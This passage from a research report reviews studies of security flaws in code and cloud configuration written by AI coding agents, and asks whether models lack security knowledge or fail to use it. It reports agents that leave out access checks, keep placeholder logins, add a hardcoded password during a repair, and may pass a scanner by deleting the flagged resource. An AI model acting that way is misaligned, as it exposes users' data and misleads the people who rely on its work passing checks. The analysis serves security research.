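These traces are good but imperfect evidence of authorship, because a person can edit a file by hand and let the agent save it under the agent's label. They identify the tool but not the model version, so the results cover whatever models Claude Code and Lovable customers had been using up to mid-2026.

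Of the 9,041 applications, 984 were web applications the researchers could reach online, and they chose 200 of these at random. Two AI agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, audited each application twice with different security guidance. They produced 11,150 reports, many of them duplicates. After merging the duplicates, the researchers had another agent trace each suspected fault through the code and try to trigger it harmlessly on the live site. Two of the researchers then reviewed the remaining faults and kept only those both judged exploitable, which left 1,186 vulnerabilities.

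Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one of these vulnerabilities, and the median number in those 182 was six. The paper rates 18% of the vulnerabilities critical and another 47% high. One application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large volume of customer information.

The 91% figure covers every kind of exploitable fault, not just public data exposure. The closest category is broken access control, which affected 64% of the applications. But this also includes cases where one logged-in customer can see another's records, so the share that exposed data to everyone must be below the combined total for access and login faults. Of the 339 access-control faults, 261 were in server-side code and only one was in a configuration file, so a tool that reads only configuration files would have missed nearly all of them.

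Researchers looked for the causes in the code, comments and history behind each vulnerability. In 658 cases (55%), the application needed a protection that the user's request had not mentioned, such as a permission check on the server, and in most of these the agent left it out. In another 174 cases, the agent had designed something for a demonstration, and its placeholder security stayed in the finished product.

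Protections also got lost as the projects grew. One agent added a check for an access key to a new part of an application but left 11 older functions without it. The paper reports 110 faults of this general kind. In 50 cases a temporary measure became permanent. One login function had a comment saying password checking would come later, and until then it admitted anyone who entered a registered email address.

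Another 100 faults appeared when an agent repaired something else. After an error in Supabase's login system, one agent added a second login with a fixed username and password written into the code. The application worked again, so nothing prompted the user to look for the new flaw. Agents also left 72 security tasks to users who did not do them. In one project, the agent saved database backups in the project folder, and the user published the whole folder on GitHub, exposing names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

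The remaining faults came from invented technical details (13) and insecure instructions (9). The second number may be far too low, because an instruction could be counted only if someone had saved it with the code. Insecure requests typed into a chat window would usually be missed.

Deng and colleagues classify 63% of the vulnerabilities as "knowledge defects", including all those involving unmentioned protections. The term covers any failure by the agent or the user to recognise what an application needs, so it does not establish that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. A model that knows how to write a permission check but does not think to add one leaves the same gap in the code as a model that does not know how.

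The sample included only open-source projects on GitHub, and businesses that keep their code private may take more or less care. Claude Code helped audit applications that it had written. To test the audit, two outside researchers examined 20 projects without seeing the audit reports and found nothing that the audit had missed.

### Would people have done better?

Lovable responded to Crissy Field's findings by calling exposure an industry-wide problem. To test that claim, we would need the exposure rate for applications that people wrote themselves.

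Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of the AI-built applications they sampled. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks common security risks in web applications, reports it in 3.74% of applications, but Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because the scope and methods differ so much. Their audit used 2.85 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), or about 14 million per application. Nobody knows how many faults the same audit would uncover in 200 applications written by people, and running it on such a group would be a straightforward next step.

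Running the same test on AI-built and conventional apps could still mislead if the two groups used different backends (the servers and databases behind an app). Suppose a scanner found critical flaws in 5% of AI-built apps and in none of 200 conventional start-ups. Chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, because at a 5% rate about 10 of the start-ups would have failed. But if the scanner mainly looked for Supabase tables that a browser can read, a start-up whose app reaches the database only through the company's own server would pass, however bad its code was. The comparison would be much more informative if it covered only start-ups that also let browsers query the database directly.

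A comparison meant to judge the code that a model writes should use matched backends, because otherwise it mixes the model's mistakes with the risks of the backend's design. But an app builder often chooses the backend for its customers. If it steers them towards a design in which one missing line exposes everything, that is part of the risk of using the builder, and a comparison with matched backends would leave it out.

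Older scans show that conventional developers also leave data open. Researchers had found 900 exposed Firebase applications by early 2024, and Laptop Mag's *Your personal data is exposed to hackers* describes a three-month study by the security firm Check Point that found dating, health and cryptocurrency apps whose data anyone with a browser could reach. We can't calculate a rate to compare with the newer scans unless we also know how many comparable apps were safe.

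UpGuard's 300,000 websites may offer the best available comparison, because they all use Supabase and received the same kind of request. Many Lovable sites carry the identifying line that Deng and colleagues searched for, so UpGuard could compare the exposure rate among sites with that line to the rate among the others. The others would still include some sites built with AI, since many professional developers now use it too. Restricting them to sites from before 2023 would help, but their owners have had years to find and fix mistakes.

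Comparing exposure rates doesn't account for the number of applications built. Lovable says that 80% of its builders have non-technical backgrounds. Without such a tool, many of them would have hired a developer, kept their records in a spreadsheet or built nothing. AI could therefore increase the total number of exposures even if its code were as safe as a professional's. At UpGuard's rate of 3%, every additional million sites on Supabase would add about 30,000 databases with personal data that anyone could read.

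## Is generated cloud configuration less secure than what people write?

Cloud configuration files are easier to compare than live applications, because researchers can run the same scanner over files from models and files from people. *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) did this and reported about 3.5 times as many scanner findings per cloud resource in the generated files as in those people wrote. But about half of the requests Shaw gave the models asked for something insecure, and many scanner findings have nothing to do with who can read the data.

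### What a scanner can tell from a file

Scanners such as Checkov, Trivy and KICS analyze the text of a configuration file. The scanner first lists the resources the file declares, such as buckets, servers, networks or permissions. It then checks them against its rules, each of which specifies a type of resource and a setting it should have. If the setting is absent or has the wrong value, the scanner reports a finding.

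A scanner doesn't examine the running system, so it can flag a file even though an account-wide block or a provider's default keeps the data private. An application can also have faults in its server-side code, where Deng and colleagues found most of the access-control problems, even if the scanner finds nothing wrong in its configuration file.

Many rules concern logging, backups or upgrades rather than access. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) reports that the two most common failures in files written from detailed security instructions were buckets that sent no notifications when files changed (583) and buckets with no copy in a second region (534). These failures may matter to a business, but they don't let a stranger read its data.

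Severity ratings give a rough idea of how serious the findings are. In *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write configurations for 458 tasks and ran Checkov on the results. GPT-5.1-codex-mini, a model from November 2025, had 3,440 failures, about 7.5 per task. Checkov rated 77% of them low or informational and 7% high. None of the 11 models had a critical failure.

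### Findings per resource

Raw failure counts make models that write very little look more secure. In the same test, CodeLlama, an old and small model, had the fewest failures, with 2,227, and models that declared more types of resource tended to have more failures. Researchers therefore often divide the number of findings by the number of declared resources and call the result vulnerability density, although many findings are not vulnerabilities in the ordinary sense.

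The earlier Terraform file for `clinic-uploads` declares two resources, a bucket and a public access block with all four switches on. Suppose a scanner has only four rules: a bucket should log who uses it, send notifications, keep a copy in another region, and have no policy that lets everyone read it. The file fails the first three, so its density is 3 failures ÷ 2 resources = 1.5, even though no stranger can open anything in the bucket.

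Suppose a second file defines six resources: the bucket, logging, notifications, copying, a block with the switches off, and a policy that lets everyone read the files. It fails only the last rule, so its density is 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17. That score is nine times better than the private bucket's, even though this bucket is exposed.

Real scanners have many more rules, and most would also flag the open block. But density still counts a missing log and a public policy equally, so it measures general tidiness more than exposure.

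### Shaw's comparison with human-written files

Shaw's benchmark, GenIaC-SecBench, was published in August 2026 and consists of 100 written requests for cloud infrastructure, 60 for a single service and 40 for systems with many parts. Shaw tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and some small open models. Claude Opus 4.6 was run in three ways and GPT-5 in two, which made 12 setups in all. Shaw gave each model a standing instruction to act as a senior cloud engineer and write production-ready code. The instruction did not mention security.

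This produced 1,196 files in Terraform and three other formats. The scanners Checkov, Trivy and KICS reported 38,803 findings in them. Checkov's free version gives no severity ratings, but the other two rated 18% of their findings high or critical and 50% low or informational. Shaw then ran the same scanners on 634 configuration files written by people.

One mistake can count more than once because the totals combine findings from three scanners. The examples on Shaw's dataset page, *GenIaC SecBench* (2026), include a Claude Opus 4.6 file in which both Checkov and KICS flagged network rules that let anyone reach the remote desktop port. The human-written files went through the same process, so repeated counting should distort the ratio between the two groups much less than the densities themselves.

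A fair comparison must also account for file size. Human-written files with a single resource had 4.51 findings per resource, while those with twenty or more had 1.10, probably because large files contain many connecting parts, such as subnets, to which few rules apply. A model that wrote only large files would therefore appear about four times safer than an equally careful person who wrote only single-resource files.

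The human-written files declared about 5 resources on average, compared with about 3 in the models' answers to simple requests and about 50 in their answers to complex ones. Without adjustment for size, the models' answers to complex requests look no worse than the human-written files.

Shaw therefore compared generated and human-written files of similar size. Among files declaring one resource, the generated ones had 4.9 times the density of the human-written ones. The ratio was 2.4 for files declaring two resources and between 1.8 and 2.3 for those declaring three to twenty. For files declaring more than twenty, it was 1.4, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). Over all sizes the ratio was 3.5, and it was between 3.2 and 3.9 for each of the 12 configurations.

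Shaw concludes from this narrow range that switching models would not help much. The cause may be that all these models learned from public code, where permissive settings are common. Shaw also warns that reviewers tend to approve a five-line bucket definition with little scrutiny, although short files had the highest ratio.

### A problem with counting resources

The figure of 4.9 for single-resource files may be too high, because Shaw's program undercounts resources in some formats. It found an average of 23 resources per generated Terraform file, but only 0.90 per file for CloudFormation, AWS's own configuration tool, and 1.15 for Kubernetes, which manages groups of servers. Shaw acknowledges that the last two counts are too low and warns against comparing densities between formats.

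The undercount could also affect the main result. Suppose a file has five resources and ten findings, a density of 2. If the program counts only one resource, the density becomes 10, and Shaw's method compares the file with human-written files that actually have one resource.

The published averages suggest this happened often. Human-written single-resource files had 4.51 findings per resource, so a ratio of 4.9 implies about 22 for generated ones. That is close to the averages for generated CloudFormation (18.7) and Kubernetes (29.1), the two formats with undercounted resources. The average for generated Terraform was only 4.6, although its smallest files were probably above that. Five of the six size groups had ratios of 2.4 or less, so the overall ratio of 3.5 also depends heavily on the single-resource group.

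The program counts Terraform more reliably than any other format. The generated Terraform files had 4.60 findings per resource and the human-written ones 2.75, a ratio of about 1.7. The generated files were also about ten times larger, so comparing files of similar size would probably raise the ratio. Shaw's paper does not give a size-matched figure for Terraform alone, but anyone could calculate one from the released data.

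Many of the generated files would not have worked. Only 27% to 35% of the files from the leading models passed a check that they followed the provider's format. A file that fails this check usually can't create a bucket, so it can't expose one either.

### Half the prompts asked for something insecure

One of Shaw's prompts requested a server with a public address and an "open SSH port", which lets people try to log in from anywhere. If a model opens the port, a scanner reports a finding even though the model followed the request. By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 prompts asked for an insecure setting like this, 33 asked for a protective one, such as a private bucket, and only 15 asked just for functionality.

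The first version of the paper wrongly described all the prompts as functional-only. Lokesh Chauhan, an outside researcher, noticed the mistake when examining the released files, and Shaw confirmed and corrected it. Chauhan also classified the prompts independently. The two classifications agree on 75 of the 100 prompts. They differ mostly on complex requests that ask for both kinds of setting, such as private connections behind a public entry point.

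| What the prompt asked for | Prompts (Shaw) | Density compared with people (Shaw) | Prompts (Chauhan) | Density compared with people (Chauhan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insecure state | 52 | 3.7 times | 49 | 3.7 times |
| A protective state | 33 | 2.4 times | 41 | 3.4 times |
| Function only | 15 | 4.0 times | 10 | 2.5 times |
| All prompts | 100 | 3.5 times | 100 | 3.5 times |

Prompts that asked for insecure settings don't explain the whole gap. When Shaw left them out, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the density of findings in the human-written files, under either classification. Even prompts that asked for protection led to more findings than the human-written files had. This is plausible because a request for a private bucket with versioning covers only two settings and leaves logging, notifications and other settings to the model.

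The functional-only prompts are the most relevant to what models do when nobody mentions security. The models did worse on these than on any other kind of prompt under Shaw's classification (4.0 times), but better than on any other kind under Chauhan's (2.5 times). The first figure comes from 149 files and the second from 103, spread over 12 configurations, so reclassifying a few prompts can change the result a great deal. Shaw accepts that the benchmark cannot isolate the models' unprompted behaviour and recommends a larger set of functional-only prompts.

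The insecure requests may also help explain why the 12 configurations were so similar, since models that all open a port when told to will all get the same finding. When Shaw removed those prompts, the range between configurations widened from 3.2–3.9 to 2.4–3.9, or to 2.5–4.2 on Chauhan's classification.

### Who wrote the human files?

The 634 human-written files came from three public collections, which the dataset page lists as aws-cloudformation-templates, iac-model-evaluation and iac-eval. The first contains sample AWS templates, and the last is a benchmark for testing models, with a reference answer for each task. The comparison is therefore largely with people who wrote examples and reference answers, rather than employees setting up a company's systems.

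That could bias the comparison in either direction. People who write examples may leave out logging and backups to keep them short, which would make human-written configuration look less secure than what people write at work. Or they may take unusual care because thousands of developers will copy the result. Shaw does not claim to know which effect is larger.

The people who wrote these files were also not asked for the open ports and public addresses in Shaw's scenarios, whereas the models were asked for them about half the time. This probably inflates the ratio for the insecure prompts.

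A fairer comparison would give people and models the same tasks. The 458 prompts in iac-eval could be used for this, because each has a reference answer. Hase and colleagues used these prompts but ran Checkov only on the models' answers. Running it on the reference answers as well would show how the two differ task by task, although it would still compare models with people who wrote a benchmark.

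### A smaller test with functional-only prompts

*Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (Konala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of server configuration, comes closer to testing what models do unprompted. The researchers asked 16 models, without mentioning security, to write a configuration for Tomcat, a program that runs web applications, using Ansible, a tool that sets up servers. They compared the results with 119 Tomcat configurations that people had published in Ansible's community library.

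Each configuration received a security score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning fewer weaknesses. The models averaged about 0.60 and the people about 0.64. Only one model, Perplexity's Sonar, scored above the overall average. None of the models used Ansible's tool for protecting passwords, and six did not set file permissions.

The researchers conclude that the models consistently did worse than people, but the gap was small. The two lowest-scoring models tied for 124th out of 135, so some people did worse than every model. Each model wrote only one configuration for the comparison, and another attempt could have scored differently.

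Konala and colleagues also checked configurations against published security benchmarks for Tomcat and the database MongoDB. Even the best human-written ones met only 24% of the requirements for Tomcat and 43% of those for MongoDB. When the researchers put the requirements in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 met 95% for Tomcat and 100% for MongoDB. This gave it an advantage, since the people had not been working from that list.

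Like Shaw's results, these show models doing worse, but by a much smaller margin. The two scales can't be converted into each other, and a weakness in a Tomcat server is a different problem from a public bucket. Still, the smaller margin makes it harder to treat 3.5 as a general measure of how much worse models are.

### Does more reasoning help?

Some models can work through a problem before they answer, a feature that Anthropic calls extended thinking. To test whether this leads to safer configuration, Shaw compared Claude Opus 4.6 in its standard form, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with extended thinking turned on. All three answered the same prompts, so the mix of secure and insecure requests cannot explain any difference between them.

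On the simple requests, extended thinking reduced density by 13% compared with the standard model (p = 0.012). The step-by-step instruction reduced it by only 1%, which was not statistically significant. Shaw therefore advises users to turn on the reasoning feature, if the model has one, rather than write "think step by step" in the prompt.

The evidence for that advice is fairly weak. Extended thinking had a similar effect on the complex requests (14%), but the result was not significant, with only 31 pairs of files. GPT-5 showed no significant change when Shaw set its reasoning effort to high. Claude's extended thinking also required a higher temperature, a setting that makes answers more varied, so reasoning was not the only thing that changed. When Shaw compared all 12 configurations and corrected for the number of comparisons, the differences between the three Claude versions were no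 longer significant.

The paper also reports a regression that adjusts for the number of resources, in which the rate of findings with the step-by-step instruction is 27% lower than the standard model's (p = 0.041). Shaw's conclusion that the instruction provides no measurable benefit is therefore too strong.

Claude hardly used the extra reasoning. On simple requests, it used a median of 29 tokens for reasoning, while the median answer was 886 tokens long. On complex requests, the medians were 151 and 18,533. Longer reasoning might have a larger effect, but this experiment can't show whether it does. A 13% reduction would bring a ratio of 3.5 down to about 3.0.

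### Files that deploy successfully

Most of Shaw's generated files failed a basic format check, so it is useful to know whether working files are more secure. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built DPIaC-Eval, a benchmark of 153 CloudFormation tasks, to find out whether models can write configurations that AWS will deploy. They tested six models, all now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1.

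The system checked each file's format and then tried to create the resources in a real AWS account kept for testing. If anything failed, it sent the error to the model and asked for a corrected file, but it gave no feedback on security. About a quarter of the files deployed on the first attempt, and about three quarters did within 15 attempts.

The researchers then ran Checkov on the files that deployed. On average, the files passed 75.3% of the security rules that applied to them, but only 8.4% of the files passed every rule. The 8.4% excludes files to which no rule applied. Counting those files as passes raises it to 20.2%.

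The first two figures are compatible. If nine rules apply to a file and it has an independent 75.3% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing all nine is 0.753⁹, or about 8%. Real rules are not independent, but the calculation shows why few files pass every rule even when they pass most of them. The low pass rate doesn't mean that 92% of the files were dangerous, since a file can fail because of one missing log.

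Three types of resource accounted for 55.1% of the failures: S3 buckets, Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand) and security groups, which control network access to servers. Zhang and colleagues do not separate public access from the other rules for buckets, which include logging and copying, so the bucket failures are not necessarily evidence of public data.

DPIaC-Eval also lacks a human baseline, although one would be easy to add because each task comes with an existing template that the researchers had deployed successfully. If those templates also passed every rule only 8% of the time, the models' result would be little evidence that AI writes less secure configuration than people do.

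### The count that is missing

No comparison of this kind appears to cover the leading models from the second half of 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, and Konala and colleagues tested models from about the middle of that year. Shaw included newer models, but also the older GPT-4o and Llama 3. Newer models may write safer files, or their files may have more findings because they define more resources.

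None of these studies reports how many generated files would make a storage bucket public, or how that number compares with the number for files people write. Shaw's data could provide a first estimate, because it includes the original files and every scanner result for both groups. The count should include only files that both remove the block and grant public access, rather than all findings about buckets, and should leave out files whose prompts asked for a public bucket.

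## Do the errors come from missing knowledge or from knowledge the model does not use?

Code that lacks a secure setting doesn't show whether the model never learned the setting or just didn't add it, and the two problems need different remedies. A model that can't produce the setting even when asked needs better training or current documentation. If the model can produce or recognise the setting but doesn't apply it unless asked, a better request or a check afterwards might be enough.

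To separate the two, a researcher can name the goal without giving the solution and see whether the same model then produces the right setting. For the `patients` table on Supabase, the researcher might try three prompts:

- **Plain request:** "Create a table for a clinic's patients."
- **Goal named:** "Create a table for a clinic's patients. Each patient may see only their own record."
- **Solution given:** the same text, plus the SQL that turns on row-level security and adds the policy.

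If a plain request produces an open table but naming the goal produces a protected one, the model must already have had the knowledge, because the prompt contained no SQL. If the table is safe only when the prompt includes the solution, the model probably had a knowledge gap. If the table is open even with the solution in the prompt, a missing fact can't be the whole explanation. The model may be too weak to follow a long prompt, or it may make mistakes when it fits the supplied lines into the rest of the file.

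### Three levels of security detail

Vargas and colleagues ran a test much like this on Terraform files for AWS in May 2026. They gave seven models 17 tasks involving storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks, with prompts at three levels of security detail. The least detailed prompts did not mention security. The middle ones named general goals, such as encrypting data and blocking public access. The most detailed listed the scanners' rules and the settings that would satisfy them. Each model wrote 170 files per level, and the researchers scanned those that Terraform accepted as valid.

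The table shows how many files passed Trivy, meaning that the scanner found no problem of medium severity or worse.

| Model | Security not mentioned | Goals named | Settings listed | Valid files with settings listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 105 | 124 | 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 78 | 84 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 51 | 24 | 146 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 121 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0 | 2 | 6 | 82 |
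| CodeLlama 13B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Magicoder 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The paper calls the first model Claude Opus 4 but gives its identifier as `claude-opus-4-5`, which belongs to the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Claude's results are a clear case of unused knowledge. It wrote almost no passing files when the prompt did not mention security, but 105 when the prompt named the security goals. Listing the exact settings added only 19 more. Gemini's results follow the same pattern, though the extra detail reduced the number of valid files it wrote, from 150 when the prompt did not mention security to 106 when the prompt listed every setting.

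The middle level is an imperfect test because "block public access" is nearly the name of the AWS feature that does it. In a stricter test, the prompt would require only that strangers not be able to open the files.

GPT-5.4 also improved when the prompt named the goals, so it had at least some of the knowledge. But its passes fell from 51 to 24 when the prompt listed the settings. Vargas and colleagues explain that the detailed prompts led it to add more parts, such as activity logs encrypted with their own key, and that it often connected these parts wrongly. In some files the key and the log depended on each other, so Terraform could create neither. Twenty of the 24 passes came from three simple storage tasks. GPT-5.4 seems to have had knowledge of the individual protections but difficulty combining them.

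The four small open models stayed near zero even when the prompt listed the settings. Three of them did so partly because they wrote fewer valid files than the large models, but WizardCoder wrote 121 valid files, more than Gemini. Since the prompt listed the settings, WizardCoder's failures can't come only from not knowing them. Vargas and colleagues conclude that the small models have trouble following instructions. About a third of CodeLlama's answers were also cut off because it ran out of room.

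Half of the prompts at every level included an example of a secure configuration, but the example changed the number of passes by at most four. Even with a secure file to copy, the models left out its protections when the prompt did not mention security.

Far fewer files passed Checkov, the other scanner. Claude had no passes when the prompt did not mention security, 4 when it named the security goals and 31 when it listed the settings. No other model had more than two passes at any prompt level. But a file had to satisfy every Checkov rule that applied to it, and the most common failures concerned notifications and copies in a second region rather than public access. At the highest prompt level, 69% of Claude's valid files passed Trivy but failed Checkov. The low Checkov pass rates are therefore weak evidence about whether models know how to keep data private.

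### Naming the flaw without the fix

Newer models behave similarly when they write application code. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, 21.8% of the models' programs were safe when the prompt did not mention security, and 84.3% when it asked for secure code.

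The researchers also tested how specific a hint has to be, using four small open models. A general request for secure code produced safe programs 33.9% of the time. Naming randomly chosen types of flaw raised this to 44.2%. When the prompt instead named the flaws that another model had judged likely for the task, the rate was 88.0%. Adding descriptions of those flaws and advice on avoiding them raised it to 91.2%.

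The names of the flaws did not include solutions, so the small models must already have had the knowledge to avoid most of them. They had failed to connect the task with the danger. Someone with no security background who builds an app would have the same difficulty, because they would not know which flaw to name.

Xu and colleagues mostly asked for short programs in which one choice decides whether the code is safe. In the Terraform study, where small models scored near zero, a file could contain many resources and had to satisfy every rule, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

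Some of the prompts in Xu and colleagues' test also asked for something unsafe. One told the model to copy a long text into a space too small for it, using a function that doesn't check the length. A model that obeyed counted as having written unsafe code. The 21.8% therefore partly measures obedience, and it probably understates how often these models write safe code for ordinary requests. The exact percentages also depend on the judgement of a small model that the researchers trained to decide which programs were safe.

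### What feedback from a scanner adds

Another way to test for unused knowledge is to point out a model's mistakes and see whether it can fix them. Vargas and colleagues gave each model the scanners' reports on its files and asked for a corrected version. GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, so it could repair many of the problems once the reports had identified them. Pass rates on Checkov improved less, rising from 8.5% to 20.8% for Claude, from 0.5% to 10.0% for Gemini and from 0.5% to 2.8% for GPT-5.4.

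WizardCoder's Trivy rate rose from 0.5% to 42.1% after the corrections, but this counts only files that were still valid, and the number of valid files fell from 397 to 171. The 72 that passed are 18% of the original 397. The rise is surprising because WizardCoder had failed at every level of detail. A small model may find it easier to act on a specific warning about one resource than on a long list of rules. A model can also pass a scan by deleting the flagged resource, and the study measured whether files were valid and secure, not whether they still worked as intended.

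The Trivy rates of the other two large models fell, Claude's from 56.8% to 49.7% and Gemini's from 42.9% to 39.0%. Vargas and colleagues left files that had already passed both scanners out of the second round, and they attribute the drops to this. That could explain much of Claude's drop but hardly any of Gemini's, because only two of Gemini's files had passed Checkov. Gemini had 60 fewer valid files in the second round, so its corrections probably broke some files, and they may have removed protections from others.

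Correcting code can also introduce security failures. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) tracked 30 Checkov rules through up to five rounds of correction, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large. The prompts asked for secure Terraform from the start. When each run was scored by its best version so far, the share of checks passed rose from 73% to 83%. But in 13.8% of runs, a rule that passed in one version showed a failure in the next. Most of these cases were ambiguous because the rule applied to several resources and some still passed. In 3.3% of runs, a rule went from passing on every resource to failing on every resource.

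Missing knowledge can't explain these lost protections, since the same model had written the correct setting one version earlier. In the broader count, 79% of the losses occurred when the model restructured the file by adding or removing resources. A protective line is easy to lose in a rewrite, especially if the model is responding to a different complaint.

### Recognising a flaw and avoiding it

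A model may be much better at reviewing code than at writing it, or the reverse. Firouzi and colleagues tested two models that are now old, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on both tasks. To test reviewing, they collected insecure configuration files for Ansible and Puppet, another tool that sets up servers, and asked the models to analyse them from a security perspective. GPT-4o recognised 80% of the flaws in 169 short snippets from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and Gemini recognised 71%. In 341 complete scripts from GitHub, GPT-4o recognised 42% and Gemini 51%.

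The lower rates are partly due to what the researchers counted as a flaw. In 75 of the 341 scripts, the flaw was a comment such as "TODO" that hints at unfinished work. GPT-4o recognised about 52% of the rest and Gemini about 62%. The flaw closest to public exposure was a service that accepts connections through every network its server is on, which can include the internet. GPT-4o found 10 of the 13 examples and Gemini found 6. With a prompt that set out the steps of a security review, GPT-4o found all 13 and Gemini found 9.

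Both models did much worse at writing secure scripts. The researchers turned the flaws from GitHub into 89 requests, and only 7% of each model's scripts were secure. When the request included the word "secure", GPT-4o's rate rose to 17% and Gemini's to 8%.

The requests steered the models towards the insecure choice, which may explain part of the large gap between what they could recognise and what they wrote. For example, a request might ask for passwords to be protected with SHA1, an outdated method, so a secure script would have to depart from the request. The test therefore measures whether a model objects to an insecure request as well as whether it has the knowledge to write secure code.

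The warnings that came with the scripts help to separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge. When the request did not mention security, 17% of GPT-4o's scripts and 37% of Gemini's were insecure but came with a warning. When the request included the word "secure", these shares rose to about 39% and 58%, while another 44% and 34% were insecure without a warning. So the word produced many more warnings than secure scripts. If the warnings were about the right flaws, the models identified the problem in more than half of these cases and usually wrote what the request specified anyway.

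Models can also recognise flaws in their own code. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) asked five older models to review 89 programs that the models had written. Each program contained a flaw, usually an arithmetic or memory error, and a mathematical solver had found an input that would trigger it. The models recognised the flaw in 70 of the 89 programs, but a general instruction to write secure code had reduced their flaw rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%.

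That result is weaker than it looks because all 89 programs were flawed, so a model that flagged every program would have scored 100%. The study does not report how often the models flagged safe code. Blain and Noiseux also run the company whose tool found the flaws. Still, the results suggest that models leave some knowledge unused even when the user asks for security in general terms, and use it only when reviewing finished code.

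### Code that comes with its own warning

A model sometimes recognises a flaw in the code it is writing and leaves it in. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven tools on 81 Python tasks, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3 that are now well out of date. Between 73% and 90% of each tool's programs had at least one vulnerability. In some, the model had added a comment such as "This is HIGHLY insecure in a real application!"

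The most common vulnerability was the exposure of sensitive information, with 381 instances. In 69% of these, the program switched on the debug mode of Flask, a Python framework for building web applications. Debug mode helps developers find errors, but on a public site it can let strangers see internal data and run their own code. Some of these programs included a comment that debug mode should be switched off before launch, but someone who accepts code without reading it won't see the comment.

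The model may have written these comments because it worked out the danger, or because it learned the setting and the warning together from programming tutorials, which often switch on debug mode and warn about it in the next line. Either way, the information was available when the model wrote the setting, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the error. Morkonda and colleagues suggest switching debug mode off by default and using the comment to explain how to turn it on.

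Amazon's CodeWhisperer never switched it on in this test. The researchers suspect that Amazon designed the tool that way, which would mean that a company can prevent this kind of error without users having to ask.

The tools applied some protections without being asked. When a task involved creating a file called `secret.txt`, they made it accessible only to its owner, possibly because the name was enough of a hint. A table called `patients` gives a similar hint, but protecting it takes a separate command, and the app works without that command.

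Morkonda and colleagues also tried naming a goal in the prompt for one task. IBM's watsonx had written a seven-line program that passed a visitor's text straight to the operating system, so an attacker could run commands. When they asked it to "validate and sanitize the input", it wrote a 36-line version with the missing checks. This is only one example, but Claude passed the same test with Terraform.

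### When the model's information is out of date

Some errors come from missing knowledge. A model learns from code that existed when its developer collected the training data, and cloud services keep changing. For example, older versions of the plug-in that connects Terraform to AWS let users turn on file versioning inside the block that defines the bucket, while newer versions require a separate block. Vargas and colleagues mostly ran version 6 of the plug-in, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, WizardCoder and Qwen often used forms that it had dropped. CodeLlama sometimes wrote code for versions of Terraform that were several years old.

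Other kinds of code have the same problem. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites earlier research in which 25% to 38% of models' calls to functions in eight Python libraries were outdated. It also cites a test in which leading models succeeded only about half the time when writing code for a particular version of a library.

A model that has seen only the old form will use it however clearly the user asks for a private bucket, so the prompt has to include current documentation. But *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, reports that adding documentation reduces errors with rarely used functions but can increase them with common ones.

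Outdated syntax is less likely than an omission to expose data, because it usually causes an error. Terraform creates nothing from an invalid file, so the user notices. In the Terraform study, outdated syntax reduced the number of files that could pass the scan, because the researchers scanned only valid files.

It could still cause harm indirectly. A user who sees an error will probably ask the model to fix it, and repairs were one source of the vulnerabilities that Deng and colleagues found. The model might remove a protection because that was the easiest way to clear the error.

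### What training rewards and what it can add

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* suggests that a model may not apply knowledge it already has because training rewards code that runs and does what the request literally asks for. A missing access rule affects neither, so a test that only checks whether the app can save and display records would score an open `patients` table as highly as a protected one. Most of the vulnerabilities that Deng and colleagues found likewise involved a protection that the request had not mentioned.

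Different training might change a model's habits. In *GENSIAC*, Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) tried this by training CodeLlama, a coding model from 2023, on 22,000 examples made from real configuration scripts with known flaws. In half of the examples, the model had to write a script from a description, and in the other half it had to inspect an existing script. The correct answer in both cases was a script with a comment marking each flaw.

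They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (P, the share of the model's warnings that are right) and recall (R, the share of flaws that it warns about):

F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

Before the training, CodeLlama missed about four out of five flaws when writing scripts (a recall of 0.198), and more than half of its warnings were wrong (a precision of 0.459). Its F1 score was about 0.28.

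| Model | F1 when writing | F1 when inspecting |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B, no extra training | 0.276 | 0.303 |
| Trained on inspection examples only | 0.244 | 0.850 |
| Trained on writing examples only | 0.667 | 0.138 |
| Trained on both | 0.771 | 0.858 |
| GPT-4, no extra training | 0.549 | 0.592 |

The second row shows that after practising only inspection, CodeLlama became very good at finding flaws in existing scripts but slightly worse at pointing them out in scripts it was writing. This is experimental evidence for the pattern in the studies of GPT-4o and other models, which still write flaws they can find on review.

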